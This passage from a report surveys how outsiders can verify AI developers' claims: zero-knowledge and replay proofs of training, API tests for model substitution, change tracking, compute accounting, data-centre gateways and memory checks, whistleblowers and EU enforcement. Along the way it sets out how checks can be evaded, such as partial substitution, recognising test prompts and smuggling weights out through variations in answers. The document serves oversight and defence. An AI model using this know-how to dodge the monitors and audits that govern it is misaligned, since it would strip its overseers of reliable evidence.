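The score is the model's average loss on held-out text minus its average loss on the passage, so losses of 3.20 and 3.05 give a score of 0.15. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped that data or made up the checkpoint. Running the new tests on 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens.

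The memorisation test works well when a developer falsely claims to have used certain data. It does not find secret additions, because the checker doesn't know which passages to test. Re-running part of the training can reveal such additions. In the experiments, even 5% of extra data from a different source in one stretch of training caused a visible jump in the weights. But a modest amount added to a few stretches could escape detection. A novelist checking for their own book knows which text to look for, but Choi and colleagues wrote that their method could not yet detect copyright violations, because it does not address small additions. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data are unknown in advance, and it requires a checker who can see the data, weights and code.

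### Recording every step

The 2023 method saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead describes a program that runs alongside the training job and adds fingerprints of the weights and data to a signed chain at every step. To save time, the program multiplies each block of weights by a fixed, narrower block of numbers and hashes the smaller result. During the run, it also repeats a random sample of steps and checks that the results match those recorded.

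Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1% of the steps repeated, their system slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory in the main tests on several GPUs. It detected added data much better than the memorisation test did. Afterwards, a checker can ask whether a particular piece of text was in the recorded data.

How much this helps depends on how much the developer wants to hide. If the developer used undeclared data in k steps, and repeating 1% of steps at random is the only thing that could expose it, the chance of detection is

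P = 1 − 0.99<sup>k</sup>.

The chance of detecting undeclared data is 99.3% if it was used in 500 training steps, 63% for 100 steps, and only 1% for a single step. A single step is enough to train once on a whole novel, so the system can reliably check whether the declared dataset is broadly the real one, but not whether one book was in it. Repeating more steps would improve the chance of detection but slow the training further.

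The recording program runs on the trainer's computers. In the fast version, its main protection is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its user can't easily understand or alter it. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot defeat this. That assumption is fairly safe for their main use, a public leaderboard of research models, where few people would spend months on cheating. It is less safe for a large company with a billion-dollar product at stake, which has better engineers and more reason to try. The formal security proof depends on a stronger link between the recorder and the checker, such as a zero-knowledge proof that the recorder ran correctly, but the speed figures come from the obfuscated version.

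### Asking someone else to repeat the run

A more direct check is for an independent party to repeat the whole training run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) call their version of this check optimistic because the customer accepts the trainer's work unless someone challenges it.

In one example, a small education company pays a larger one to train a model on its data and later suspects that the trainer added misinformation. The customer hires an auditor, who trains the model again with the same settings, data and random seeds. The trainer and the auditor each put hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree and compare roots. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then has to examine only the training between that checkpoint and the one before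 it. This also protects the trainer, because an auditor can't just declare that the training was wrong. A trainer who refuses to open part of the tree fails the audit.

This works only if honest runs match exactly, even though floating-point results differ between types of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute with extra precision and log which way it rounded values close to a rounding boundary, so that the auditor could round them the same way. They got identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and for GPT-2 with 117 million.

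When hired trainers disagree, *Verde* first finds the training step where their results diverged and then searches within that step as it does for inference. Trainers do not have to save every step. Suppose each saves N checkpoints during the run. After a dispute, it repeats only the disputed interval, saving N more checkpoints within it, and so on. The share of the run it has to repeat is

1/N + 1/N<sup>2</sup> + 1/N<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(N − 1).

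Saving 20 evenly spaced checkpoints divides a training run into segments of about 5% each. For a model with 8 billion weights, those checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. Saving 100 reduces each segment to about 1% of the run but increases the storage to a few terabytes.

Resolving a dispute takes little computing, but the duplicate run takes a lot. *Verde*'s exact arithmetic made training a model with 1 billion weights about 60% slower, so two trainers would together use about 3.2 times the computing of one ordinary run. That may be acceptable to a customer with a small model and a good reason for suspicion. For a leading developer's model, it would mean paying for another run that could cost $100 million and giving an outsider all the data, which a rival would be the least likely to get. The method also starts from data that the customer supplied, so it doesn't need to check where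 the data came from.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep the data and weights secret, and the checker would not have to repeat the training run. The proof has to cover much more than a proof of inference does, because for every step it must show that the developer correctly ran the model on the examples and computed the gradient, and that the new weights follow from the old ones.

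Garg and colleagues formally defined zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023. They showed that a committed model came from running a declared procedure on a committed dataset, but the model was logistic regression, a simple statistical method much older than modern AI. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits them with early measurements of which parts of training take the most computation to prove.

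Kaizen, published in 2024, extended such proofs to neural networks and improved how proofs of many steps combine into one. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier, took about 15 minutes. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for a step with 16 images. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving 18,000 steps, the length of Choi's GPT-2 run, would take about six months.

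ZkAudit added a way to answer questions about the secret data afterwards. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, tested it on MobileNet v2, an image classifier designed for phones, and on a small system that recommends films. Proving a training step on one image took 47.5 seconds with the coarsest arithmetic they reported and 328 seconds with the finest. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. Switching to arithmetic that the proof could handle lowered the classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

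Newer systems handle language models by proving less. VeriLoRA, described by Xia and colleagues, proves one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small add-on. A proof takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. VFT takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and can combine the steps of a whole run into one certificate.

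| System | What the proof shows | Largest model | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Training steps ran correctly on committed data | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| ZkAudit | The same, plus answers to later questions about the data | MobileNet v2 | 47.5 to 328 seconds per image |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step ran correctly | 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
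| VeriDP | Each step followed a declared privacy procedure | 11.2 million weights | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model gets a stated score on text the auditor picks | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

VeriDP comes closest to checking whether a developer followed a stated training procedure. It proves that each training step limited the influence of any one example and added the declared amount of random noise, which together make it hard to extract personal data from the model. This rule is precise enough to write as equations. Before anyone could prove a vaguer claim, such as "We trained the model to be honest", someone would have to turn it into a list of data, scoring rules and steps.

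zkLLMPoT lets a developer prove how well a finished model predicts text that an auditor chooses. The developer commits to the model before the auditor picks the text, so the developer can't tune the model to it. Although the name is short for a proof of training, the system doesn't prove anything about how the model was trained. The proof takes the same time however long training lasted, which is why the system can handle a model with 13 billion weights. The reported timings cover the model's main operations, not a complete audit.

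### A blueprint for the largest models

None of these systems could prove a full training run by a leading developer. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the obstacle was how people had built such proofs, not zero-knowledge proofs themselves. They estimate that their blueprint, designed for a model like Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, would add 2–10% to the cost of training, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had put the overhead at about 500,000 times. They expect a deployable proof of concept by about mid-2029.

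Most of the saving comes from proving only a random sample of the work:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to its dataset, starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes the results.
3. Devices under the auditor's control hash the data travelling between servers.
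4. The auditor picks steps, and positions within them, at random. The developer repeats the chosen work from stored weights and proves that the numbers at those positions are correct and match both sets of hashes.

Without the devices in the third step, the developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

The blueprint uses 4,605 random samples. If 1% of the numbers in a set are wrong, the chance that every sample misses them is about 10<sup>−20</sup>. If only one in a million is wrong, the samples will miss the errors more than 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on the other hashes to expose some of these smaller changes and list a firm guarantee as an open problem.

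Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, one proposal is to prove ten complete steps and about 10,600 smaller pieces for roughly $326,000, or about 0.3% of a $100 million training budget. The rest of the 2–10% overhead comes from making the training exactly repeatable and hashing the intermediate numbers.

The blueprint is at its strongest on compute limits, because exceeding a limit by a wide margin leaves many traces. A developer could use a larger model than it declared, but then the weights would not fit the shapes in its commitment. Running extra steps would produce extra rounds of traffic between servers, which the auditor's devices would count. If it trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the training inputs would catch it with probability

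P = 1 − α<sup>−Q</sup>.

Seven checks are enough for a 99% chance of detecting a developer that used twice the declared data. Detecting one that used 10% more than declared takes 49 checks. The proofs needed to check a compute limit this way might cost only $15,000 to $25,000. The result would apply only to the monitored machines, so it would not rule out a hidden training run elsewhere.

### How much of the blueprint exists

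Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured part of the overhead. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and compared ordinary training with exactly repeatable training. Repeatable training was 1.6% slower with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. The results are encouraging, but the overhead grew with text length and the test used far fewer GPUs than a leading developer would.

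The estimate for hashing is less certain. The version described in the paper adds 1.6–3.3%, but the budget assumes that better code will reduce this to 0.5–1.5%. Adding 3.3% to the 8.2% gives 11.5%, which is no longer a single-digit overhead. Large runs also usually divide each layer among the GPUs in a server, which then have to exchange their results. The existing ways to make that exchange repeatable reduce its bandwidth by 64–89%. The paper proposes new software for it.

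The biggest gap is the proof itself. As of June, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The authors call this their riskiest milestone and say that failure would mean redesigning the whole protocol. Their interim target is a proof for a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The full proof is one of 13 open problems. Others include building an auditable device that can hash traffic at full network speed and matching that traffic to the numbers the developer committed to.

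Proofs of inference have advanced quickly since then. The largest model in the blueprint's survey of earlier work had 13 billion weights, and in November Anthropic's FlashProve handled one with 400 billion. This makes the 36-month estimate more plausible, but FlashProve does not prove gradients and uses whole-number arithmetic. Meeting the estimate also depends on auditors getting devices into data centres.

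The design covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. It excludes mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the leading ones, and does not yet cover reinforcement learning or training runs spread across several data centres. A developer could use the design to prove that a public filtering program would flag less than a stated share of its pre-training data as weapons material. The developer could not yet prove that it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, because that usually happens after pre-training.

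Honest developers could also be wrongly accused of cheating, because computer chips occasionally make silent errors. By one estimate, a run of this size would have roughly 100 to 1,000 of them. A single error looks the same as deliberate tampering, so a regulator would need a rule for how many failed checks amount to evidence of cheating, and nobody has a reliable one yet.

### A copyright claim, from commitment to answer

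ZkAudit's copyright audit has a published procedure and a price. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried it on a public collection of 1,020 training photographs of flowers. Suppose that a photographer believes a company used her picture to train a flower classifier:

1. The company makes a commitment to each training image and publishes the list in a fixed order.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which the model will see the images.
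3. The company trains the model and proves that each step was correct. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
4. The photographer sends an audit function, which is a program to run on the secret data. This one reduces each image to a set of numbers describing its features, does the same for her photograph, and reports whether any training image is too similar.
5. The company runs the function and publishes the answer with a proof. The proof also shows that the data and weights are the ones it committed to.
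6. The photographer, or anyone else, checks the proofs.

The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. This doesn't include proving how the model was trained, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate would cost at least $282 for a model whose accuracy is within one percentage point of normal. At 10 cents each, searching a billion images would cost about $100 million, so the procedure is affordable for a small specialist model but not for a general image generator.

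If the answer is no, the photographer has strong evidence that no image in the committed dataset is similar to hers by the chosen measure. She learns nothing else about the company's data, and she doesn't have to find an expert whom both sides trust.

The similarity measure needs scrutiny, because one that is too strict will miss a cropped or recoloured copy, while one that is too loose will flag every photograph of a tulip. The photographer can propose a measure, but the company can decline to run it, and might well do so if it expects a match.

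### The data outside the commitment

A hash identifies a file but does not show where the file came from. The company may have bought the image, copied it from a website or generated it with another model that had trained on the photographer's work. The commitment would be equally valid in all three cases. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that a full audit must also establish that the input data are valid and that the company prepared them correctly. They suggest adding proofs of database queries, which would show that the images came from a particular database but not how they got into it.

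The model's starting point also affects what a proof covers. ZkAudit can begin from random weights or from a public model that has already been trained. The flower experiment fine-tuned an existing model, so its proof covers the flower images but not the pictures the original model learned from. If the photographer's work was among those earlier pictures, the company could truthfully prove that its own dataset did not contain it, even though the model had learned from it.

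*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, considers a company that trains a model on privately scraped data and then on the trust's data. It recommends proof-of-learning to detect this, although Fang and colleagues had published ways to forge such proofs seven months earlier. A zero-knowledge proof that starts from random weights is better because it rules out earlier training. The proof would also have to cover every training step, which so far is practical only for small models.

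A company could truthfully prove how it trained a model, then train the model further on other material and give customers the result. The proof would still be valid, but for weights that nobody uses. To rule this out, the company has to show, using attestation or a proof of inference, that the answers customers receive come from the weights in the final commitment.

The novelist could also test the model without relying on the company's account of its data. With a method like zkLLMPoT, the company would commit to the model, she would choose passages from her book, and the company would prove how well the model predicts them. Unusually good predictions are a common sign of memorisation, although the model could have learned a much-quoted passage from reviews. Poor predictions would be weak evidence that the company didn't train on her book, because Choi and colleagues found that the memorisation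 score starts to fall soon after a model trains on a passage.

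## Showing that nothing was left out

A company can prove how it trained one model without disclosing another. Every audit artefact has this limit, because it provides no evidence of anything the developer kept out of it. A signed log covers only the events that somebody entered in it, an attestation covers only the machine that produced it, and a zero-knowledge proof covers only the weights or data behind a commitment.

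That is why "this did not happen" is the hardest claim to support. To rule out a secret training run, a checker would have to look everywhere one could have taken place. The practical alternative is to find a second source that would have registered the missing thing and compare it with the developer's account. The right source depends on what might be missing:

- If a developer omits an entry from its log, the customer or company on the other side of the event may have its own record.
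- An unreported copy of a model takes up memory or disk space, though the disk could be in any building.
- A large unreported training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months and uses a lot of electricity.
- If a developer changes a model after its audit, the model's answers usually change too, and anyone with access to the API can collect them.

### What a random sample can rule out

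Suppose a bank gives a regulator a list of every question its staff sent to a developer's model last year. The regulator picks 100 at random, asks the developer to find each one in its signed log, and the developer finds them all. If a share m of the bank's questions were missing from the log, the chance of drawing 100 without hitting a missing one would be (1 − m)<sup>100</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible:

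(1 − m)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03.

The regulator can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the questions are missing. Dividing three by the sample size gives the same answer, so if the developer found all of 3,000 sampled questions, the limit would fall to 0.1%. If the developer failed to find one of the original 100, the limit would rise to about 4.7%.

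This only works if the regulator drew the sample of 100 questions, since a developer would choose ones it had logged. The developer must also have committed to the contents of its log, for example with a co-signed root, before learning which questions the regulator picked. Otherwise it could add any missing ones afterwards.

The source of the list matters just as much. If the list had come from the developer's own log, all 100 questions would have been in the log, whatever the developer had left out. METR's tracing of messages had a milder form of this problem, since OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Even a good list supports conclusions only about what is on it, so the bank's list is not evidence about other customers.

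The 3% also measures how much is missing, not how important it is. If the bank sent a million questions and the developer deleted the ten most damaging, a sample of 100 would miss all ten about 99.9% of the time.

### Testing a model through its API

A customer's answers can also reveal whether a company is serving the model it named. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for open-weight models. The checker sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. The distance between the two sources is

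D = A + C − 2B,

where A is the average match between pairs of the API's answers, C is the same for the trusted copy, and B is the average match between one answer from each. If both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero.

With 20 to 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta released, and each audit cost less than $1. A difference doesn't prove fraud, because a company may have compressed the weights or made a setup error. But some of the 11 were further from Meta's model than a completely different model would have been.

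The test is much weaker against a provider that substitutes only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a full model with answers from a quantised one. When 20% came from the quantised model, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantised version. Asking a model its name was also unreliable, since the provider can instruct it to give another one. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and treat them differently. Cai and colleagues concluded that no purely software-based test reliably catches a determined provider.

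Later tests address parts of this problem. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so the provider can't easily single them out. The checker ranks each of the API's answers among many answers to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the model. If the provider is honest, every rank should be equally likely.

Honest providers also differ from one another. They may use a higher temperature, penalise repeated words or add hidden instructions, and a test that ignores these differences will wrongly flag some of them for substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish such settings from substitution. A setting tends to shift all of a provider's answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that are very unlikely under the named model. The program first estimates the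 temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose improbability exceeds the expected level by more than three standard deviations, and compares that count with what honest settings can produce.

They checked this on 143,955 real responses. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. But when the answers were long and used the provider's default settings, the test caught one version of the previous release of the same model at most 7% of the time, even when that version wrote a quarter of the answers. With short answers, the test caught the same version 78% of the time when it wrote a quarter of them, but the test almost never flagged services using four-bit weights.

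Under the same calibration, the two earlier tests caught none of the 10% substitutions. This suggests that their earlier success rates depended on knowing the provider's settings, but Mei and colleagues adapted the tests themselves, so someone else should repeat the comparison. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates what share of the requests went to another model, which would help a customer who wants a refund.

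All of these tests compare the API with a model the checker can run. If the weights are secret, the checker can use the developer's official API as the reference instead, which exposes dishonest resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which matches a model's answers to those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

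Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence, but not proof, of which model answered, and that an endpoint that passes today may not pass next month. Their method also can't catch the developer, because the developer runs the official API used as the reference.

### Watching for changes after an audit

An outsider can still compare the current behaviour of a developer's API with its past behaviour. If a regulator records a baseline from the model on the day of the audit, it can look for later changes without seeing the weights.

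*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to do this. Some APIs return the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token, and checked whether the average probabilities had shifted. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Monitoring one endpoint for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices.

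The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody confirmed them. Two providers declined to share details and two others did not reply. The method also needs probabilities that most APIs do not return. Of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 23% returned them.

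*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a method that needs only the text. It looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two tokens, because even a tiny change to the weights tends to make one of them more likely. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. That match is good evidence that the method works, but only one of the eight changes was confirmed.

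Neither method shows what changed. New chips or a software update could have the same effect as new weights, so an alarm gives a regulator little more than a reason to ask questions. A change that doesn't affect the first token could also go unnoticed. If the auditors tested a private copy, the baseline may not have come from the audited model. Proofs that bind each answer to a model would avoid this problem but would take much more computing.

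### Adding up a data centre's work

A secret training run may produce no answers that outsiders can test, but it does use chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* bases much of its approach on accounting for them. The paper separates the question of whether the operator of a known data centre has declared all the large jobs run there from the question of whether anyone has an undeclared data centre.

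For a known data centre, the method is compute accounting. The checker adds up the declared work, checks that it is real, and compares the total with what the chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and they run for 90 days at 40% of full speed. They can do about

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

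If the operator accounts for 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the remaining 0.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> is too little for a new training run above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. But if the chips ran at 50% of full speed, 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations are unaccounted for, which is enough for such a run. The conclusion depends on how fast the chips ran, which the operator knows much better than the checker.

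An honest operator's declared total can also differ from the number of operations its chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A dishonest operator could give the same explanation for a gap of that size, so the checker needs to know how much repetition the declared training required.

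An operator could also fill the gap by declaring work that never happened. To prevent this, the checker picks declared jobs at random and has parts of them recomputed on a separate cluster that it trusts. Cankaya's exact replays are one way to compare the results, and the logged batch sizes help expose extra work running alongside the declared work. The operator's inputs, code and weights have to enter the second cluster, so it must be secure against the checker as well as the operator.

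*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an option in which each chip issues a signed certificate for every job and stores the number issued. If the chip has issued 412 and the operator hands over 411, the checker knows that one is missing. In a stricter version, a chip's functions are limited unless it regularly receives confirmation that its certificates have been collected. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes similar "receipts" from a separate processor that guards each AI chip. It lists as an open problem how to stop an operator from bringing in undeclared computing disguised as training data. Counting certificates also doesn't reveal chips that the operator never declared.

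### Network taps, memory checks and power meters

Other proposals measure a data centre from outside its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The checker receives the hashes and can later demand that the data behind any of them be sent to a secure facility for recomputation. Passive optical splitters send each side a copy of the light in the cables, so each can confirm that the other's equipment is working correctly.

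The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret job out, though it cannot stop the job from running. For that to work, it has to be the only way for data to leave the building, so somebody must also guard the site. Small, hard-to-check variations in a model's answers could still carry hidden information. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate, with 200,000 GPUs fully occupied, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out this way in under three days. Exact recomputation should prevent most of this leakage.

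Checkers can look for an unreported copy of a model by testing a server's memory. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a proposal based on memory challenges and proofs of erasure, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The general idea of such a check is to fill the memory that the declared model doesn't use. Suppose a server has 640 gigabytes of memory and its declared model takes up 500. The checker sends 140 gigabytes of random data to fill the rest, then asks for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. Random data can't be compressed, so a server that answers correctly and quickly has no room for a second large model.

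This approach is attractive because operators might not have to replace or modify their hardware. But the checker has to know how much memory the server really has and how fast it could fetch the missing pieces from somewhere else. A passed check applies only to that server at that moment. No published method, including this one, can show that nobody has a copy of the weights on a disk in another building.

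Power meters give a rougher picture. Training and inference use electricity in different patterns, and an operator would find it harder to fake the readings of a meter it doesn't control than the output of software on its own machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* treats the roughness as a possible advantage between rival states, because a coarse reading is less likely to reveal commercial secrets. However, a checker may not be able to tell a forbidden job from a permitted one of similar size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists predicting the power use of a declared job as an unsolved problem.

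| Method | What exists | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing randomly chosen work | Prototypes; Cankaya's emulator has run a 4-billion-weight model | Inputs, code and weights, if the second cluster leaks |
| Counting certificates on chips | Proposals; some of the underlying security features are already common | Details of every job, if the chip's protection fails |
| Hashing traffic at a gateway | A design and a software simulation running at about 39 megabits a second; a typical link carries 100,000 | Customers' data, if the secure facility leaks |
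| Checking memory | A proposal | The approximate size of the declared model |
| Measuring power | Early measurements of chips | The type and timing of jobs, if readings are detailed |

None of these is ready to settle a serious dispute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms for overseeing models in use and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of them, but he rated none as adequate against a state running its own models. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven mechanisms he checked.

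None of the methods in the table can detect an undeclared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for one using satellite images, records from suppliers, financial audits and inspections. It treats satellite images as a supplement because they are easier to get around than its main methods.

### Records and people outside the developer's control

Some of the most useful evidence is already in other organisations' files. A developer that rents its chips can't edit the cloud company's bills, which show how many chips it used and for how long. These bills give a checker an independent total for compute accounting. Ansari draws on earlier proposals for cloud companies to act as record-keepers and verifiers, and thinks the same idea could extend from training to models in use. That would be harder, because cloud companies would have to handle a huge number of small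 requests, and monitoring them would intrude on users' privacy.

Bills don't show what the chips were doing, and some developers don't rent chips from another company. Google, for example, is both a developer and a cloud company, so its internal records would not give a checker a source independent of the developer.

Customers can supply the list that the sampling calculation needs. If a thousand customers save their own conversations and a regulator samples from all of them, the developer can't influence which events the regulator checks. The result covers only those customers, who may differ from everyone else. People who suspect a problem are probably more likely to save and volunteer their records.

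Victims have the strongest motive to keep evidence, and Hugging Face's logs showed how much that evidence can establish without the developer's help. Victims' records can reveal an incident that the developer left out. But a victim has to notice the harm first, so finding nothing in those records is only weak evidence that no incident took place.

People inside the company can testify about activity that was never logged. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts interviews and whistleblower programmes among its six layers of verification, and notes that both are fairly simple, have precedents and need little new technology. An interviewer can ask several employees separately about the same month and look for contradictions. How well this works depends on how well the employees can lie. The paper says better lie detection might help, but warns that governments could abuse it.

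The chance that a whistleblower exposes a secret depends on how many people know it and how loyal they are. If 100 people know about a hidden training run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. With ten people it falls to 18%. Both figures are probably too high, because employees do not decide independently and a company with something to hide would choose loyal staff. Fear of retaliation lowers the chance further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites press reports that leading AI companies have in some cases suppressed whistleblowers, and proposes narrow, confidential channels that would let staff report violations without publishing the company's secrets.

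Silence from the staff is therefore only modest evidence that nothing happened. A report from one of them can be far more useful, because it narrows the search. If an engineer names a cluster and a week in March, the checker can ask for the power readings, bills and network records for that cluster and week.

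## Obtaining the evidence and using it before a regulator or court

A whistleblower can tell a checker which cluster and which week to examine, but the company still holds the records. Whether it has to hand them over depends on who is asking. The European Commission can now demand a model's weights. Someone suing in an American court can demand relevant evidence if the effort of producing it is proportionate to what is at stake. A rival cannot demand evidence unless it sues or persuades a regulator to act.

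### What the European Commission can demand

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to take a model off the market (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

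Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires providers to draw up, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Act also lets it fine a provider whose answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, so it can punish an omission it discovers later even if it never proves the violation that the omission concealed. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

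The European Commission can also evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access that a provider may have to give, including the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have. This is far more than independent evaluators usually get. Access to the hosting machines is especially useful because evaluators could hash the weights that serve customers and compare the result with a hash of the weights they tested.

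The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did. This keeps the test questions secret by legal order, whereas the Gemini trial used an enclave. But it leaves the provider without its own record of the test to compare with the Commission's if it disputes the result. A signed record of each answer would help, but the regulation's article on access doesn't require one.

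The Act leaves a large gap for unreleased models because it does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the Commission might have to fight for the right to examine it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

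The Commission is also short of staff. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) puts the enforcement team at 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Europe appointed 60 outside experts in June who will help, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). But three investigators needed weeks to understand one incident, even with a cooperative company and about $400,000 of free computing.

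### Logs that European law will require later

The AI Act's logging duty is not yet in force. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must automatically record events throughout their life, so that people can trace situations in which a system became risky or changed substantially. The company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the duty's start for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duty starts in August 2028.

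Six months is a short retention period for disputes, because a rejected applicant may not learn that a program turned them down until after the logs are deleted. Article 12 also does not require the provider to hash the logs or show them to outside witnesses, so a provider could comply by keeping ordinary files that an administrator can edit. The article covers only listed uses, which do not include a laboratory testing an agent's hacking skills, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models contain no similar duty to record every output.

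National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, and many are behind schedule. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

### Audits under American state law

Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of AI models. It requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Each developer writes its own framework, so it can make the framework easier to follow by committing to little.

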